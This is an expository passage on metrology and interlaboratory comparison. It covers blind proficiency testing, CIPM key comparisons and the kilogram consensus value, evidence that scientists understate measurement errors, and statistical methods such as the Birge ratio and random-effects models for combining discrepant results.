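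Forensic laboratories face the same problem. *Blind testing in firearms* cites research suggesting that open tests are often too easy and that examiners may behave differently when they know they are being tested. In 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended blind proficiency testing as a more precise test of a worker's accuracy. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the programme that the Houston Forensic Science Center later set up. Staff create mock cases and submit them alongside real ones in six sections, including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. The laboratory still takes the open tests that accreditation requires. The mock cases check the laboratory's whole process, but they cannot show how it compares with others because they are used in only one laboratory.

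### Does taking part improve results?

Scores usually improve as laboratories gain experience. *Benefits of a Pharmacology Antimalarial Reference Standard and Proficiency Testing Program* found that overall z scores fell by 41 per cent between the first and last rounds of a scheme for laboratories that measure antimalarial drugs. The organisers helped laboratories trace their systematic errors, and later results were more accurate. *The Italian External Quality Assessment Program for Cystic Fibrosis Sweat Chloride Test* reports that the eleven laboratories that kept taking part improved significantly.

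Neither result includes a comparison with similar laboratories outside the scheme. The Italian figure also covers only laboratories that stayed in the scheme, and those that do badly may leave. The same difficulty affects *Evaluation of a worldwide EQA scheme for complex clonality analysis*, a study of laboratories that test whether a patient's immune cells descend from a single cell, as they do in lymphoma. For one of its two gene targets, first-time participants averaged 90.0 per cent and fifth-time participants 98.6 per cent. For the other, the averages were 90.6 and 98.7 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

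The CDC report found the same pattern in American medical laboratories and listed several explanations. Some involve better work on patient samples, such as replacing an unreliable method, but others do not, such as laboratories learning how the reporting forms work or giving up a test they kept failing. In a study by the College of American Pathologists, half of the investigations into repeated failures found and corrected a technical problem, and only 4.4 per cent attributed the failures to the survey's format or materials. These corrections are better evidence of improved patient testing than falling failure rates, because laboratories use the same instruments on patient samples.

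The report nevertheless found no study that clearly showed that taking part reduces errors on patient samples. It recommended following a group of laboratories over several years and comparing their proficiency scores with their error rates in routine work. Disguised samples like those in the blood-lead study would be one way to measure those error rates.

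## How do countries show that their measurement standards agree?

The reference laboratory that valued the cereal at 10.0 grams of sugar relied on weights that another laboratory had calibrated, and that laboratory relied on a third. This chain of calibrations ends at a national metrology institute. Usually no higher laboratory can give the institute an assigned value, so the institutes compare their standards with each other.

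### The 1999 arrangement

A regulator that receives a calibration certificate from abroad has to decide whether to accept it. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) drew up an arrangement, *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), to give regulators a basis for that decision. Institutes from 38 countries and two international organisations initially signed it. By January 2021 it covered 258 institutes, according to *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021), a notice from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM).

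The directors of the institutes sign the arrangement, for which they need their governments' approval. It is not a treaty and creates no legal obligations, and each institute remains solely responsible for its own results. In part one of the arrangement, the institutes recognise how closely their standards agree, as shown by key comparisons. In part two, they recognise each other's calibration certificates. An institute may join only part one.

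For part two, an institute declares its calibration and measurement capabilities. These are the services it normally offers customers, each with the smallest uncertainty it can provide, usually at 95 per cent confidence. Its regional metrology organisation reviews the claims, and a joint committee of the regions and the BIPM analyses them before they enter a public database. The institute also needs a quality system. It can have an outside accreditation body assess this system or choose another way of assuring quality.

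Key comparisons test the uncertainties that national measurement institutes claim. The consultative committees of the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), each responsible for a field such as mass, choose comparisons that cover the main techniques in that field. An institute's published uncertainties must be consistent with its results. If its standard deviates significantly from the reference value and nobody resolves the cause, the deviation is recorded in the key comparison database. The institute must then withdraw the affected calibration service or publish a larger uncertainty for it.

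### Calculating the reference value

The usual procedure for analysing the results comes from *The evaluation of key comparison data* (Cox, 2002). *Proposed guidelines for the evaluation of key comparison data* (Bich, Cox and colleagues, 2002) gives the steps in detail. The guidelines assume that one stable object travels round all the institutes, and that each institute measures it independently, states a standard uncertainty and has normally distributed errors.

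The reference value (y) is a weighted mean of the results (x), with weights that depend on the stated standard uncertainties (u):

y = Σ(x / u²) / Σ(1 / u²)

1 / u²(y) = Σ(1 / u²)

An institute that claims half the uncertainty of another therefore gets four times the weight. A chi-squared test then checks whether the claims are believable:

χ² = Σ (x − y)² / u²

If the stated uncertainties are right, this sum is on average one less than the number of institutes. The results fail the test when a sum at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.

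Suppose four institutes weigh the same 1 kg standard. Their results are in micrograms (µg), or millionths of a gram, above 1 kg.

| Institute | Result | Standard uncertainty | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 40% |
| B | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| D | 40 | 10 | 10% |

The weighted mean is 7.4 and χ² is 13.0, above the limit of 7.8 for four results, so the results fail the test. D contributes 10.6 of the 13.0.

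The institute running the comparison asks D to check its arithmetic, without saying how far off D's result is or in which direction. If D finds no numerical error, the result stands and goes to all the participants. After that, the participants can change or remove a result only if they all agree and something has clearly invalidated the comparison, such as damage to the travelling standard.

If the inconsistency remains, Bich and colleagues replace the weighted mean with the median. A computer draws a random value for each institute from a normal distribution whose mean is the institute's result and whose standard deviation is its stated uncertainty, then takes the median of the four values. It repeats this a million times. The average of the medians, here about 9, becomes the reference value, and their standard deviation becomes its uncertainty. Bich and colleagues consider the median suitable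 when up to about a third of the results are discrepant.

Cox later proposed using the largest consistent subset. The analyst finds the largest group of results that passes the chi-squared test and calculates the weighted mean from that group alone. Without D, χ² falls to 1.2, against a limit of 6.0, and the reference value is 3.8. D still receives a published deviation, which is now 36 µg instead of 33. Excluding D protects the reference value if D made a mistake, but makes it less accurate if D is right and the other three share an error. Other methods keep every result and increase all the stated uncertainties.

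### The degree of equivalence

Each institute's published result is its degree of equivalence, which consists of its difference from the reference value (d) and the expanded uncertainty of that difference (U):

d = x − y

U(d) = 2 × √(u²(x) − u²(y))

For two institutes, i and j, the pairwise version is:

d = x_i − x_j

U(d) = 2 × √(u²(x_i) + u²(x_j))

The reference value cancels out of the difference between two institutes' results. An institute is discrepant if its difference from the reference value is larger than the expanded uncertainty of that difference, and a pair of institutes is discrepant if the same is true of the difference between their results. This is the same rule as a limit of 1 on the En score.

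The first formula has a minus sign because an institute's result is part of the mean it is compared with. If random error makes the result too high, the mean also rises a little, so the gap between them is smaller than it would otherwise be. The usual rule for the uncertainty of a difference, which combines both uncertainties by addition, holds only when the two errors are independent.

If two institutes report independent results, each with a standard uncertainty of 10, the mean of the results has a standard uncertainty of 7.1. Each institute's distance from the mean is half the difference between the two results. That difference has a standard uncertainty of 14.1, so the distance has a standard uncertainty of 7.1. Subtracting the variance of the mean from the variance of one result gives the same answer, √(100 − 50) = 7.1, whereas adding the variances would give 12.2.

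To derive the variance of an institute's distance from the mean, let w = u²(y) / u²(x) be the institute's share of the weight. The distance is then (1 − w)x minus the contribution of all the other institutes. These two parts are independent, with variances (1 − w)²u²(x) and u²(y) − w²u²(x), which add up to u²(x) − 2w·u²(x) + u²(y). Since w·u²(x) equals u²(y), the sum is u²(x) − u²(y). If an institute did not contribute to the mean, its error is independent of the mean, so the variance of the distance is u²(x) + u²(y).

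### Linking regional comparisons to the global one

A comparison run by a consultative committee normally includes only the institutes with the most experience in the field. Regional organisations run comparisons for the others. A regional comparison does not produce its own reference value, so some institutes take part in both comparisons to link the regional results to the committee comparison's reference value.

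Suppose institute L was 3 µg above the reference value in the global comparison. In the regional comparison, which uses a different weight, L reports 50 µg. A value consistent with the global reference would then be 47 µg, so a regional participant that reports 55 µg is 8 µg too high. The *Report on EUROMET key comparison of multiples and submultiples of the kilogram* describes a European example in which 11 laboratories measured five weights from 100 milligrams to 10 kilograms. Most of the results were consistent with the reference value of the global comparison.

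The random errors of the linking institute, L, in both comparisons affect every regional participant's result. CIPM therefore asks the regional organisations to include enough linking institutes to keep this uncertainty low. The calculation also assumes that L's bias is the same in both comparisons.

### The kilogram since 2019

Until May 2019, the kilogram was the mass of the International Prototype, a platinum-iridium cylinder. The definition now fixes the value of the Planck constant, so in principle any institute can realise the kilogram with its own experiment. Most institutes use a Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force. The others use a sphere of nearly pure silicon-28. They calculate the number of atoms from the sphere's volume and atomic spacing, convert that number to a mass, and add the mass of the thin surface layer.

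Eight determinations of the Planck constant in 2017, before the new definition of the kilogram took effect, differed by as much as four standard uncertainties (Stock and Davidson, 2026, *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*). The Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM) therefore decided that institutes should not yet calibrate customers' weights from their own experiments. They would instead use a consensus value, updated after each of a series of key comparisons.

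In each comparison, the institutes determine the mass of one or two of their own 1 kg standards and send them to the BIPM, which weighs them against each other. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent one, in which the BIPM measured 468 mass differences. For standards weighed in vacuum, the BIPM's weighing added an uncertainty of about 1.5 µg, while the institutes' own results had uncertainties of 12 to 54 µg. The BIPM's reference standards needed only to be stable, because an error in their assigned mass shifts every institute's result equally.

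The table shows the results in micrograms, relative to the mass scale that the BIPM has preserved from the old prototype. The two institutes listed, Canada's National Research Council (NRC) and Germany's Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), claimed the smallest uncertainties in 2019 and 2021.

| | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of institutes | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Reference value | −18.8 | −15.2 | −10.7 |
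| χ² (limit in brackets) | 5.2 (12.6) | 8.9 (15.5) | 5.5 (16.9) |
| NRC | −3.4 | +3.8 | +9.5 |
| PTB | −39.9 | −46.3 | −18.5 |
| NRC minus PTB | 36.5 ± 34.8 | 50.1 ± 36.2 | 28.0 ± 36.2 |

All three comparisons pass the chi-squared test, but in 2019 and 2021 NRC and PTB differed by more than the expanded uncertainty of their difference. In 2021 the two together had 71 per cent of the weight, so the reference value lay between their results and was discrepant with both. The chi-squared test did not detect this because the other seven institutes had large uncertainties and added little to the sum. Nine institutes make 36 pairs, so one or two pairs should exceed their limits by chance. But NRC and PTB differed in the same direction in both years, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

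PTB later found that its software had overestimated the background in X-ray measurements of the surface layer on its silicon spheres, and had therefore underestimated the oxygen in the layer. The correction added about 15 µg, and PTB concluded from its older data that the error had affected its 2019 and 2021 results similarly. Its result rose by 28 µg between 2021 and 2024, so the correction explains only about half of the change.

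In 2024, NRC was 20.2 µg above the reference value, just outside its expanded uncertainty of 19.8 µg. With ten institutes, at least one would fall outside its interval by luck about 40 per cent of the time. But NRC had also been 15 µg above the reference value in 2019 and 19 µg above it in 2021, which looks more like bias.

The 2024 results include examples of both versions of the uncertainty formula. NIST, the US institute, contributed to the mean, so the uncertainty of its difference from the mean fell from 13.5 to 11.8 µg. CMS/ITRI, from Chinese Taipei, did not contribute because Chinese Taipei is an associate, not a member state, so the uncertainty of its difference rose from 37.1 to 37.7 µg.

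### The consensus value

If the institutes had calibrated weights using their own experiments in 2021, the same weight would have had a certified mass about 50 µg higher in Canada than in Germany. They avoid this by using a consensus value for the mass of the old prototype, expressed as an offset from 1 kg. Institutes whose standards trace back to the BIPM can apply the offset without recalibrating anything. In February 2021 the prototype's official mass became 2 µg less than 1 kg, and in March 2023 the CCM changed the difference to 7 µg.

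CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) explains the latest revision, which took effect on 1 March 2026. The calculation starts from the unweighted mean of the reference values from the three comparisons, −14.9 µg, which would have changed the consensus value by about 8 µg. The CCM's rules allow it to limit each change to 5 µg so that the value does not change abruptly when experiments improve or different institutes take part. It applied this limit and set the value at −12 µg.

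This calculation still includes PTB's error, because the 2019 and 2021 reference values have not changed. If both PTB results were 15 µg too low, correcting them would raise those reference values by about 5 and 4 µg. The mean of the three would then be about −11.8 µg, almost exactly the value the CCM adopted for stability.

The consensus value has a standard uncertainty of 20 µg, which the CCM chose as typical of a mature experiment. This is larger than the uncertainty NRC, NIST or PTB claims, so these institutes cannot yet pass on the full accuracy of their experiments to customers. The CCM will let institutes use their own results only after at least five experiments produce consistent results in two consecutive comparisons and other conditions are met.

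### Objections

A reference value can be wrong if the participants share an error. CIPM acknowledges that a reference value is not necessarily the best estimate and that some participants may be closer to the truth. The silicon experiments are not fully independent. In 2024, CMS/ITRI measured only the surface layer of its sphere and relied on PTB for its other properties, including its volume. The Japanese institute and PTB each used a sphere from the same earlier international project and remeasured only its volume and surface. An error in the inherited data could therefore affect all three results. Kibble balances do not use these data, so a large error of this kind should appear as a gap between the two methods, but an error common to both methods would remain hidden.

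Another problem with the weighted mean is that an institute that understates its uncertainty gains influence over the reference value. At a 2002 meeting of CCAUV, the consultative committee for acoustics, ultrasound and vibration, Filliben of NIST argued strongly against using the weighted mean. *Consistency measures for peer-to-peer comparisons* (Steele and Douglas, 2006) presents tests that compare institutes only in pairs, without a reference value. In the kilogram comparisons, the pairwise differences revealed the conflict between NRC and PTB when the overall test did not. But a pairwise test cannot show which institute is wrong, and the kilogram needs a single value that everyone can use.

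Institutes also have some choice over what they submit for comparison. They declare their own capabilities, choose which standards to send, and can respond to a bad result by publishing a larger uncertainty. In 2024, the two standards sent by the Chinese institute gave results 195 µg apart. Neither the institute nor the BIPM found the cause, and they agreed to withdraw one of the two. That seems reasonable, since the standard may have lost mass at the institute between the main measurement and the stability check before its trip to the BIPM. But the withdrawal removed the largest anomaly in the comparison. Stock and colleagues published the withdrawn result, so readers can judge the decision. Publishing a larger uncertainty also has a drawback for the institute, because customers can see in the database that another institute offers a better service.

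Finally, key comparisons are rare and reflect institutes' best work. The CCM decided in 2023 to hold the kilogram comparisons every three years instead of every two. The 2024 results came from measurement campaigns that often lasted weeks or months, and NIST had carried out detailed investigations that reduced the unexplained part of its uncertainty from about 24 to 9 µg. Such results provide little evidence about the quality of an ordinary calibration for a customer, so the arrangement relies on quality systems and supplementary comparisons for that.

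The long gaps also matter for regional links. PTB's deviation from the reference value changed from −31 µg in 2021 to −8 µg in 2024. If a regional comparison in 2024 had relied on PTB alone for its link and used the 2021 deviation, every participant's result would have been off by about 23 µg.

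## How often do scientists understate their own errors?

In 2019 and 2021 the Canadian and German results for the kilogram differed by more than their stated uncertainties could explain, and the German institute later found a mistake in its software. One case cannot show how common such mistakes are, but physicists have measured some quantities dozens of times over a century, and several researchers have used those measurements to check how accurate the stated errors were.

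### The distance to the Sun

The astronomical unit is the average distance between the Earth and the Sun. In *Enduring Values* (1972), W. J. Youden, the statistician behind the Youden plot, collected 15 determinations of it, each with stated limits of error, from Newcomb's in 1895 to a Soviet one in 1961. In *Measurement Error*, a teaching sheet that reproduces Youden's charts, Cherry points out that each best value lies outside the limits reported by the previous investigator.

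Some misses are normal, because both values contain random error. If two investigators are equally precise and the limits are one standard uncertainty either side of the value, the second value falls outside the first one's limits about 48 per cent of the time. Even so, the probability of fourteen misses in a row is well below one in a thousand.

Youden's second chart has 24 values for the speed of light obtained over about 30 years. They span 3.5 km per second, although half the claimed errors are well under 0.5 km per second. Different methods do not explain the spread, since the 15 values from one type of instrument cover almost the whole range.

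The third chart comes from a single laboratory in Ottawa, where physicists measured the acceleration due to gravity by timing a falling rule in an evacuated tube. They made 32 drops with each of two rules calibrated with equal care. The averages, 980.6139 and 980.6124 cm/s², differed by about eight times the standard uncertainty calculated from the scatter of the drops, a discrepancy that a team with only one rule would not have seen.

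Youden chose these examples to make a point, so they cannot show how common the problem is. He had already complained in *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961) that a laboratory's calculated error was no better a guide to its real error than the laboratory's tidiness.

### The surprise index

*Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) reviewed past measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants of physics and found that the reported uncertainties consistently underestimated the actual errors. One example is Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge. Fifteen years later it turned out to be off by 0.6 per cent, or three standard deviations, because Millikan had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air.

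Researchers can measure this problem with the surprise index, the fraction of new results that lie more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old result. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, explain that the index would be 2 per cent if the new results followed a normal distribution with the old mean and standard deviation. For physical constants, it was between about 10 and 40 per cent.

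The 2 per cent benchmark depends on the new value being much more precise than the old one. If both are equally uncertain, chance alone gives a surprise index of about 10 per cent, the bottom of the observed range. But Henrion and Fischhoff compared old estimates with the best modern values, according to CCSP's *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft chapter from the US climate science programme. The 2 per cent benchmark is therefore about right for their comparison.

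Henrion and Fischhoff also examined recommended values, which experts calculate by combining the available measurements. The error bars on these values should account for every source of uncertainty. According to CCSP, the error bar on the recommended speed of light did not include the modern value for about 25 years in the early twentieth century. The bar covered only one standard deviation, so a single miss would be unremarkable. Successive recommendations also reuse older data, so the repeated misses may reflect one mistake carried forward.

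Henrion and Fischhoff compared these results with psychological experiments on overconfidence. When people give a range they think has a 98 per cent chance of containing some quantity, the true value typically falls outside it 20 to 45 per cent of the time. The comparison is reasonable because physicists also rely on judgement when they estimate possible systematic errors, but similar failure rates do not prove a common cause.

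### Judging an old error bar without the truth

Nobody knows the true value of a physical constant, so these studies need a substitute. One option is a later measurement, on the assumption that it is better. This is usually true in physics, where *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) found that new measurements of fundamental constants typically had uncertainties 1.8 times smaller than the best earlier one. The assumption fails in medicine, where new studies were typically less precise than the best earlier study.

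A later value can also be wrong. Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 settled on a value about 17 km per second too low. Anyone who checked earlier work against that value would have wrongly faulted some of the better measurements. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016), a blog post on the history of physical constants, recounts that the low values led some physicists to suggest that the speed of light was changing.

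Error bars can also be misread. The Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements of subatomic particles, publishes plots of how its recommended values have changed. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* counts six quantities that have moved outside their original error bars. These bars cover 68 per cent, not 95, so about a third of the quantities should move outside them. If six is half of the total, as the post implies, chance would put at least six outside their bars about one time in seven.

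The post disputes the Group's description of most of the plots as "a dull progression toward greater precision". The count fits the Group's description, but there are too few plots to reveal a modest understatement of error. The plots also partly reflect the Group's own decisions, because it discards older data when it considers newer experiments more reliable.

Comparing measurements directly with each other avoids choosing a "true" value. Bailey did this on a much larger scale than anyone before him.

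### Forty-one thousand measurements

Bailey collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each with at least five independent measurements and clearly stated uncertainties. He paired every measurement of a quantity with every other and calculated

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two results and u₁ and u₂ their standard uncertainties. This is the same test that key comparisons apply to pairs of institutes. He converted all the error bars to the 68 per cent level first, and weighted the pairs so that a quantity with many measurements did not swamp the rest.

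| Data | Measurements | Pairs with z above 2 | Pairs with z above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical trials | 5,580 | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 8,469 | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 12,380 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 14,097 | 35% | 12% |
| Key comparisons (part of the row above) | 3,712 | 23% | 6.2% |
| Fundamental constants | 320 | 22% | 7.8% |
| Expected from a normal distribution | | 4.6% | 0.00006% |

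For the constants, 22 per cent of pairs differ by more than 2 and 14 per cent by more than 3. The share above Henrion and Fischhoff's threshold of 2.3 must therefore be between 14 and 22 per cent, which is within their range of 10 to 40 per cent.

The data depart most from the normal distribution far from the centre. They fit a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails. The smaller a number called its degrees of freedom, the more often extreme values occur, and as this number grows very large, the curve approaches the normal distribution. Bailey's estimates of the degrees of freedom range from 1.6 for interlaboratory comparisons to 3.3 for medicine.

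This method can both underestimate and overestimate how often scientists are wrong. Measurements that share a bias agree with each other, so Bailey treats his results as a lower bound. But two studies may also disagree because they measured slightly different things. The worst disagreement in the medical data is over fever rates after two types of whooping cough vaccine, and the trials differed in their patients and in how they defined minor side effects. Each trial's error bar may have been right for what that trial measured.

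### Are most error bars about right?

Some of the disagreement comes from a minority of bad results. One wrong measurement affects every pair it belongs to, which is four of the ten pairs in a set of five. In larger sets, if about 6 per cent of the measurements are far off, roughly 12 per cent of the pairs will include at least one of them. Removing the gravitational constant alone made large disagreements noticeably rarer among measurements of the fundamental constants.

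An earlier analysis of particle data dropped the 20 per cent of results that disagreed most. The remaining disagreements were much milder, but differences above 5 were still more common than the fitted curve predicted.

Bailey's own analysis supports part of this reply. He estimated the typical ratio of ordinary errors to stated errors, where 1 means that the stated errors are correct. The ratio is 1.0 for medicine and 1.3 for interlaboratory comparisons. For physics it is between 0.7 and 0.9, so physicists may slightly overstate their everyday errors. This changes the picture from 1986, because the main problem is that a few results are wrong by many times their stated error, rather than that every error bar is a little too narrow.

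Anyone using the results cannot tell in advance which ones to drop. Quantities with ten or more measurements had tails about as heavy as the rest, and the fundamental constants had some of the heaviest. Bailey also cites a project that repeated 100 psychology studies and found no significant link between the researchers' expertise and whether their results held up.

### Why large errors survive

Scientists have traced such errors to a variety of causes. At CERN's electron–positron collider, currents leaking from a nearby railway disturbed measurements of a particle's mass for years before anyone noticed. At NIST, a ring that held samples in position slipped slowly over 35 years and distorted several measurements of radioactive half-lives. Some causes are simple blunders, as when one laboratory reported a radioactivity of 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram for a water sample whose true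 value was about 31.

Bailey suggests how careful people miss errors like these. A team tests its result by changing the conditions and seeing whether the result changes. These checks usually reveal large hidden errors, but when only a few of them are independent, some errors are missed. He also assumes that possible errors follow a power law, in which very large errors are rare but much less rare than under a normal distribution. Failures in software and electricity grids follow similar laws.

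Together these assumptions give roughly the distribution he observed, with

degrees of freedom = number of independent checks − 1 + exponent of the power law

If the exponent is 1, two degrees of freedom correspond to only two independent checks. That seems plausible, since most of a team's checks share the same people, equipment and theory. But Bailey did not measure the exponent or the number of checks separately, so the good fit does not prove the mechanism.

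Incentives are another possible cause, because a small error bar makes a result look more valuable. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, describes how the experts who recommend values for the constants face a related choice between safety and precision. But if scientists routinely made their error bars too small, the middle of Bailey's distribution would be too wide, and in physics it is not. Shrinking every error bar by the same factor would also leave the tails normal. Incentives could still explain individual cases, such as a laboratory that ignores one awkward source of error.

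A third explanation is expectation bias. A team that gets a surprising result looks for mistakes and often finds some, while a team that gets the accepted value stops looking. Measurements would then cluster around the accepted value even if it is wrong. In the 1960s and early 1970s, six measurements of a parameter that describes a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has found the reason.

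Bailey found a similar pattern across physics, where two measurements are more likely to agree if they were published around the same time. This could come from researchers' expectations, but also from teams in the same period using the same methods. The medical data do not have this pattern.

However, expectation bias cannot be the main cause of the heavy tails, because it makes results agree and so hides errors. Participants in interlaboratory comparisons do not know the expected answer, and their results have the heaviest tails of all. Bailey expects that removing the bias from physics would make the tails there heavier too.

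He also ruled out several other causes. Old, poor data are not the cause, since 93 per cent of the interlaboratory results were less than 16 years old. Selective publication is too weak an explanation, because it would take millions of rejected studies to produce one false result at five standard deviations. Fraud is unlikely to matter much, since he took most of the data from reviews that would have left out withdrawn results.

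### Remedies

Blind analysis guards against expectation bias. A colleague or a computer program adds a secret number to the result, and the team removes that number only after it has made all its corrections and settled on an error bar. Because the team does not know the answer until then, it cannot use an answer that looks right as a reason to stop looking for mistakes.

The best test would compare blinded and unblinded measurements of the same quantities. Bailey's interlaboratory data allow only an indirect test, because the participants were effectively blind. The heavy tails in these data suggest that withholding the answer does not make error bars accurate, although it does stop people from hiding disagreements. The comparison is imperfect because these studies also include commercial laboratories and difficult chemical measurements.

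Youden's remedy was to change the apparatus deliberately. In his view, a laboratory changes almost nothing during its own measurement, while the next laboratory changes everything, so nobody can tell which component caused a difference. For the Ottawa experiment, Cherry describes a design with two rules, two clocks and two air pressures. The team makes the same 64 drops as before, but divides them among four combinations:

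| Drops | Rule | Clock | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | A | low |
| 16 | 1 | B | high |
| 16 | 2 | B | low |
| 16 | 2 | A | high |

Comparing the first two rows with the last two gives the effect of the rule. Each rule was used equally often with each clock and each pressure, so the effects of the clocks and pressures cancel. The team can compare the clocks and the pressures in the same way, and every comparison uses all 64 drops. This measures errors that the team would otherwise have to estimate on paper, but only for the components it thinks to vary.

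Regular comparison between laboratories also seems to help. For physical standards such as mass and length, results from the six most active national institutes had about 10 degrees of freedom, much closer to a normal distribution than results from other institutes. Bailey attributes this to shared methods and frequent comparisons. On chemical measurements, the same six institutes did no better than others, with about 2 degrees of freedom.

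Particle physics may be improving too, since measurements of stable particles made after 2000 have lighter tails than older ones. But two very similar experiments produced more than a third of the newer measurements, so some of the apparent improvement could come from errors those two experiments share.

People who use published results can instead allow for larger errors than the authors state. In Bailey's data, covering 95 per cent of the differences between two measurements takes limits of 3.5 combined standard uncertainties in medicine and 9 in interlaboratory comparisons, rather than the usual 1.96. Hammitt and Shlyakhter treat the ratio between the true and the stated standard deviation as uncertain. This raises the chance of an error above two stated standard deviations from 5 to about 25 per cent for physical measurements, and to almost 50 per cent for forecasts of population and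 energy use. Their model assumes that nobody overstates an error, which Bailey's physics data contradict, so it probably widens some error bars that were already wide enough.

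## What can be done with results that disagree beyond their stated errors?

Someone who distrusts published error bars may still need a single value, such as the sugar content of the breakfast cereal. The five laboratories' averages were 10.2, 9.9, 10.6, 10.1 and 9.2 grams per 100 grams. Suppose each laboratory now states a standard uncertainty (u) of 0.15 grams per 100 grams, which it believes covers every source of error.

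The usual way to combine such results is the weighted mean from key comparisons, which weights each result by 1/u², where u is its stated uncertainty. If the errors are independent and the stated uncertainties are right, no other weights give a smaller uncertainty. Here all five results have a stated uncertainty of 0.15, so the weights are equal, the mean is 10.0, and its uncertainty is 0.15/√5, or 0.067.

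The chi-squared test shows that 0.067 is too small an uncertainty for the mean. The squared distances from the mean add up to 1.06, and dividing by 0.15² gives a χ² of 47. If the stated uncertainties were right, five results should give a χ² of about 4, and a value as high as 47 would occur by chance less than once in 500 million times. At least some of the laboratories have missed a source of error, but nobody knows which laboratories they are or what they missed.

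### Multiply every error, or add a new one

The physicist Raymond Birge proposed in 1932 that the analyst enlarge all the stated uncertainties by the same factor until they match the scatter. The usual factor is the Birge ratio:

R = √(χ² / (n − 1))

where n is the number of results. For the cereal it is √(47.1 / 4), or 3.4, so the uncertainty of the mean rises from 0.067 to 0.23. The mean does not move, because multiplying every uncertainty by 3.4 leaves the relative weights as they were. The method assumes that every laboratory understated its error by the same factor, so a laboratory that claimed 0.15 should have claimed 0.51, and one that claimed 0.05 should have claimed 0.17.

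The random-effects model instead adds the same amount, the between-laboratory variance (s_L²), to every laboratory's variance. Like the model behind the collaborative study, it assumes that laboratory biases come from a distribution centred on zero, but it takes the size of each laboratory's measurement error from the uncertainty that laboratory stated. Each result then gets the weight 1/(u² + s_L²), where u is the stated uncertainty.

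Statisticians have several ways to estimate s_L². The Mandel-Paule method tries different values until χ², recalculated with the enlarged uncertainties, equals n − 1. The DerSimonian-Laird method, the most common one in medicine, gets there in a single step:

s_L² = (χ² − (n − 1)) / (Σw − Σw² / Σw), where w = 1/u²

If the formula gives a negative number, the analyst sets s_L² to zero, which gives the ordinary weighted mean. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values for s_L, updates it with the data and averages over the updated range, so the final uncertainty includes the uncertainty about s_L.

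For the cereal, both formulas give an s_L² of 0.2425, so s_L is 0.49. The uncertainty of the mean is √((0.0225 + 0.2425) / 5), or 0.23, the same as with the Birge ratio. The two approaches always agree when all the laboratories state the same uncertainty.

Chemists call this missing component dark uncertainty, a term from Thompson and Ellison's *Dark uncertainty* (2011). They compared the uncertainties that analysts calculated from itemised budgets with the reproducibility standard deviations of the same methods, and found that the calculated uncertainties were generally much too small. A 2012 technical brief from the Analytical Methods Committee, also titled *Dark uncertainty*, suggests that this happens because analysts easily overlook a source of error and may unconsciously favour information that makes their uncertainty look small.

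### One laboratory claims to be three times better

Now suppose laboratory E, which found 9.2, states an uncertainty of 0.05 instead of 0.15. None of the measurements have changed.

| Method | All state 0.15 | E states 0.05 | E's share of the weight in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, errors as stated | 10.00 ± 0.07 | 9.51 ± 0.04 | 69% |
| Weighted mean with Birge ratio | 10.00 ± 0.23 | 9.51 ± 0.24 | 69% |
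| Random effects, DerSimonian-Laird | 10.00 ± 0.23 | 9.99 ± 0.31 | 21% |
| Random effects, Mandel-Paule | 10.00 ± 0.23 | 9.99 ± 0.23 | 21% |

Each weight is inversely proportional to the square of the stated uncertainty, so E now counts nine times as much as any other laboratory. The weighted mean falls to 9.5, below four of the five results. The Birge ratio rises to 5.8, but multiplying every uncertainty by it leaves the relative weights, and so the mean, unchanged.

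In the random-effects model, E's advantage in weight almost disappears. The DerSimonian-Laird estimate of the between-laboratory variance, s_L², is 0.455, so E's total variance is 0.4575 and each other laboratory's is 0.4775. When the typical bias is about 0.5 or more, it hardly matters whether a laboratory's own error is 0.05 or 0.15.

The two estimates of s_L differ here, at 0.67 and 0.50. The DerSimonian-Laird formula measures the scatter around the stated-error mean of 9.5, which E has pulled away from the other laboratories' results. Mandel-Paule measures it around the final mean.

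Which answer is better depends on why E's uncertainty is so small. If E is three times as careful about everything, including calibration and extraction, the Birge mean is better because it stays close to E's result. If E only has a steadier instrument, its small error bar is no evidence that its bias is small. *Bayesian model selection* (2021) reports a simulation study that suggests random effects are the safer choice. The random-effects model still estimated the mean well when the Birge assumption was true, but the Birge approach could be unreliable when the random-effects model was true.

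A random-effects model gives poor measurements nearly as much influence as excellent ones, so a laboratory that removes its biases adds little to the weight of its result.

### The gravitational constant

Newton's gravitational constant, G, sets the strength of the attraction between two masses. It is a hard case for both methods because the force between laboratory-sized objects is tiny.

Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019), in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value*, analysed sixteen measurements of the gravitational constant published since 1982. The results range from 6.67191 to 6.67559, in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². Their standard deviation is 0.00109, about four times the median stated uncertainty of 0.00026. χ² is 198, where about 15 would be expected, and the Birge ratio is 3.6.

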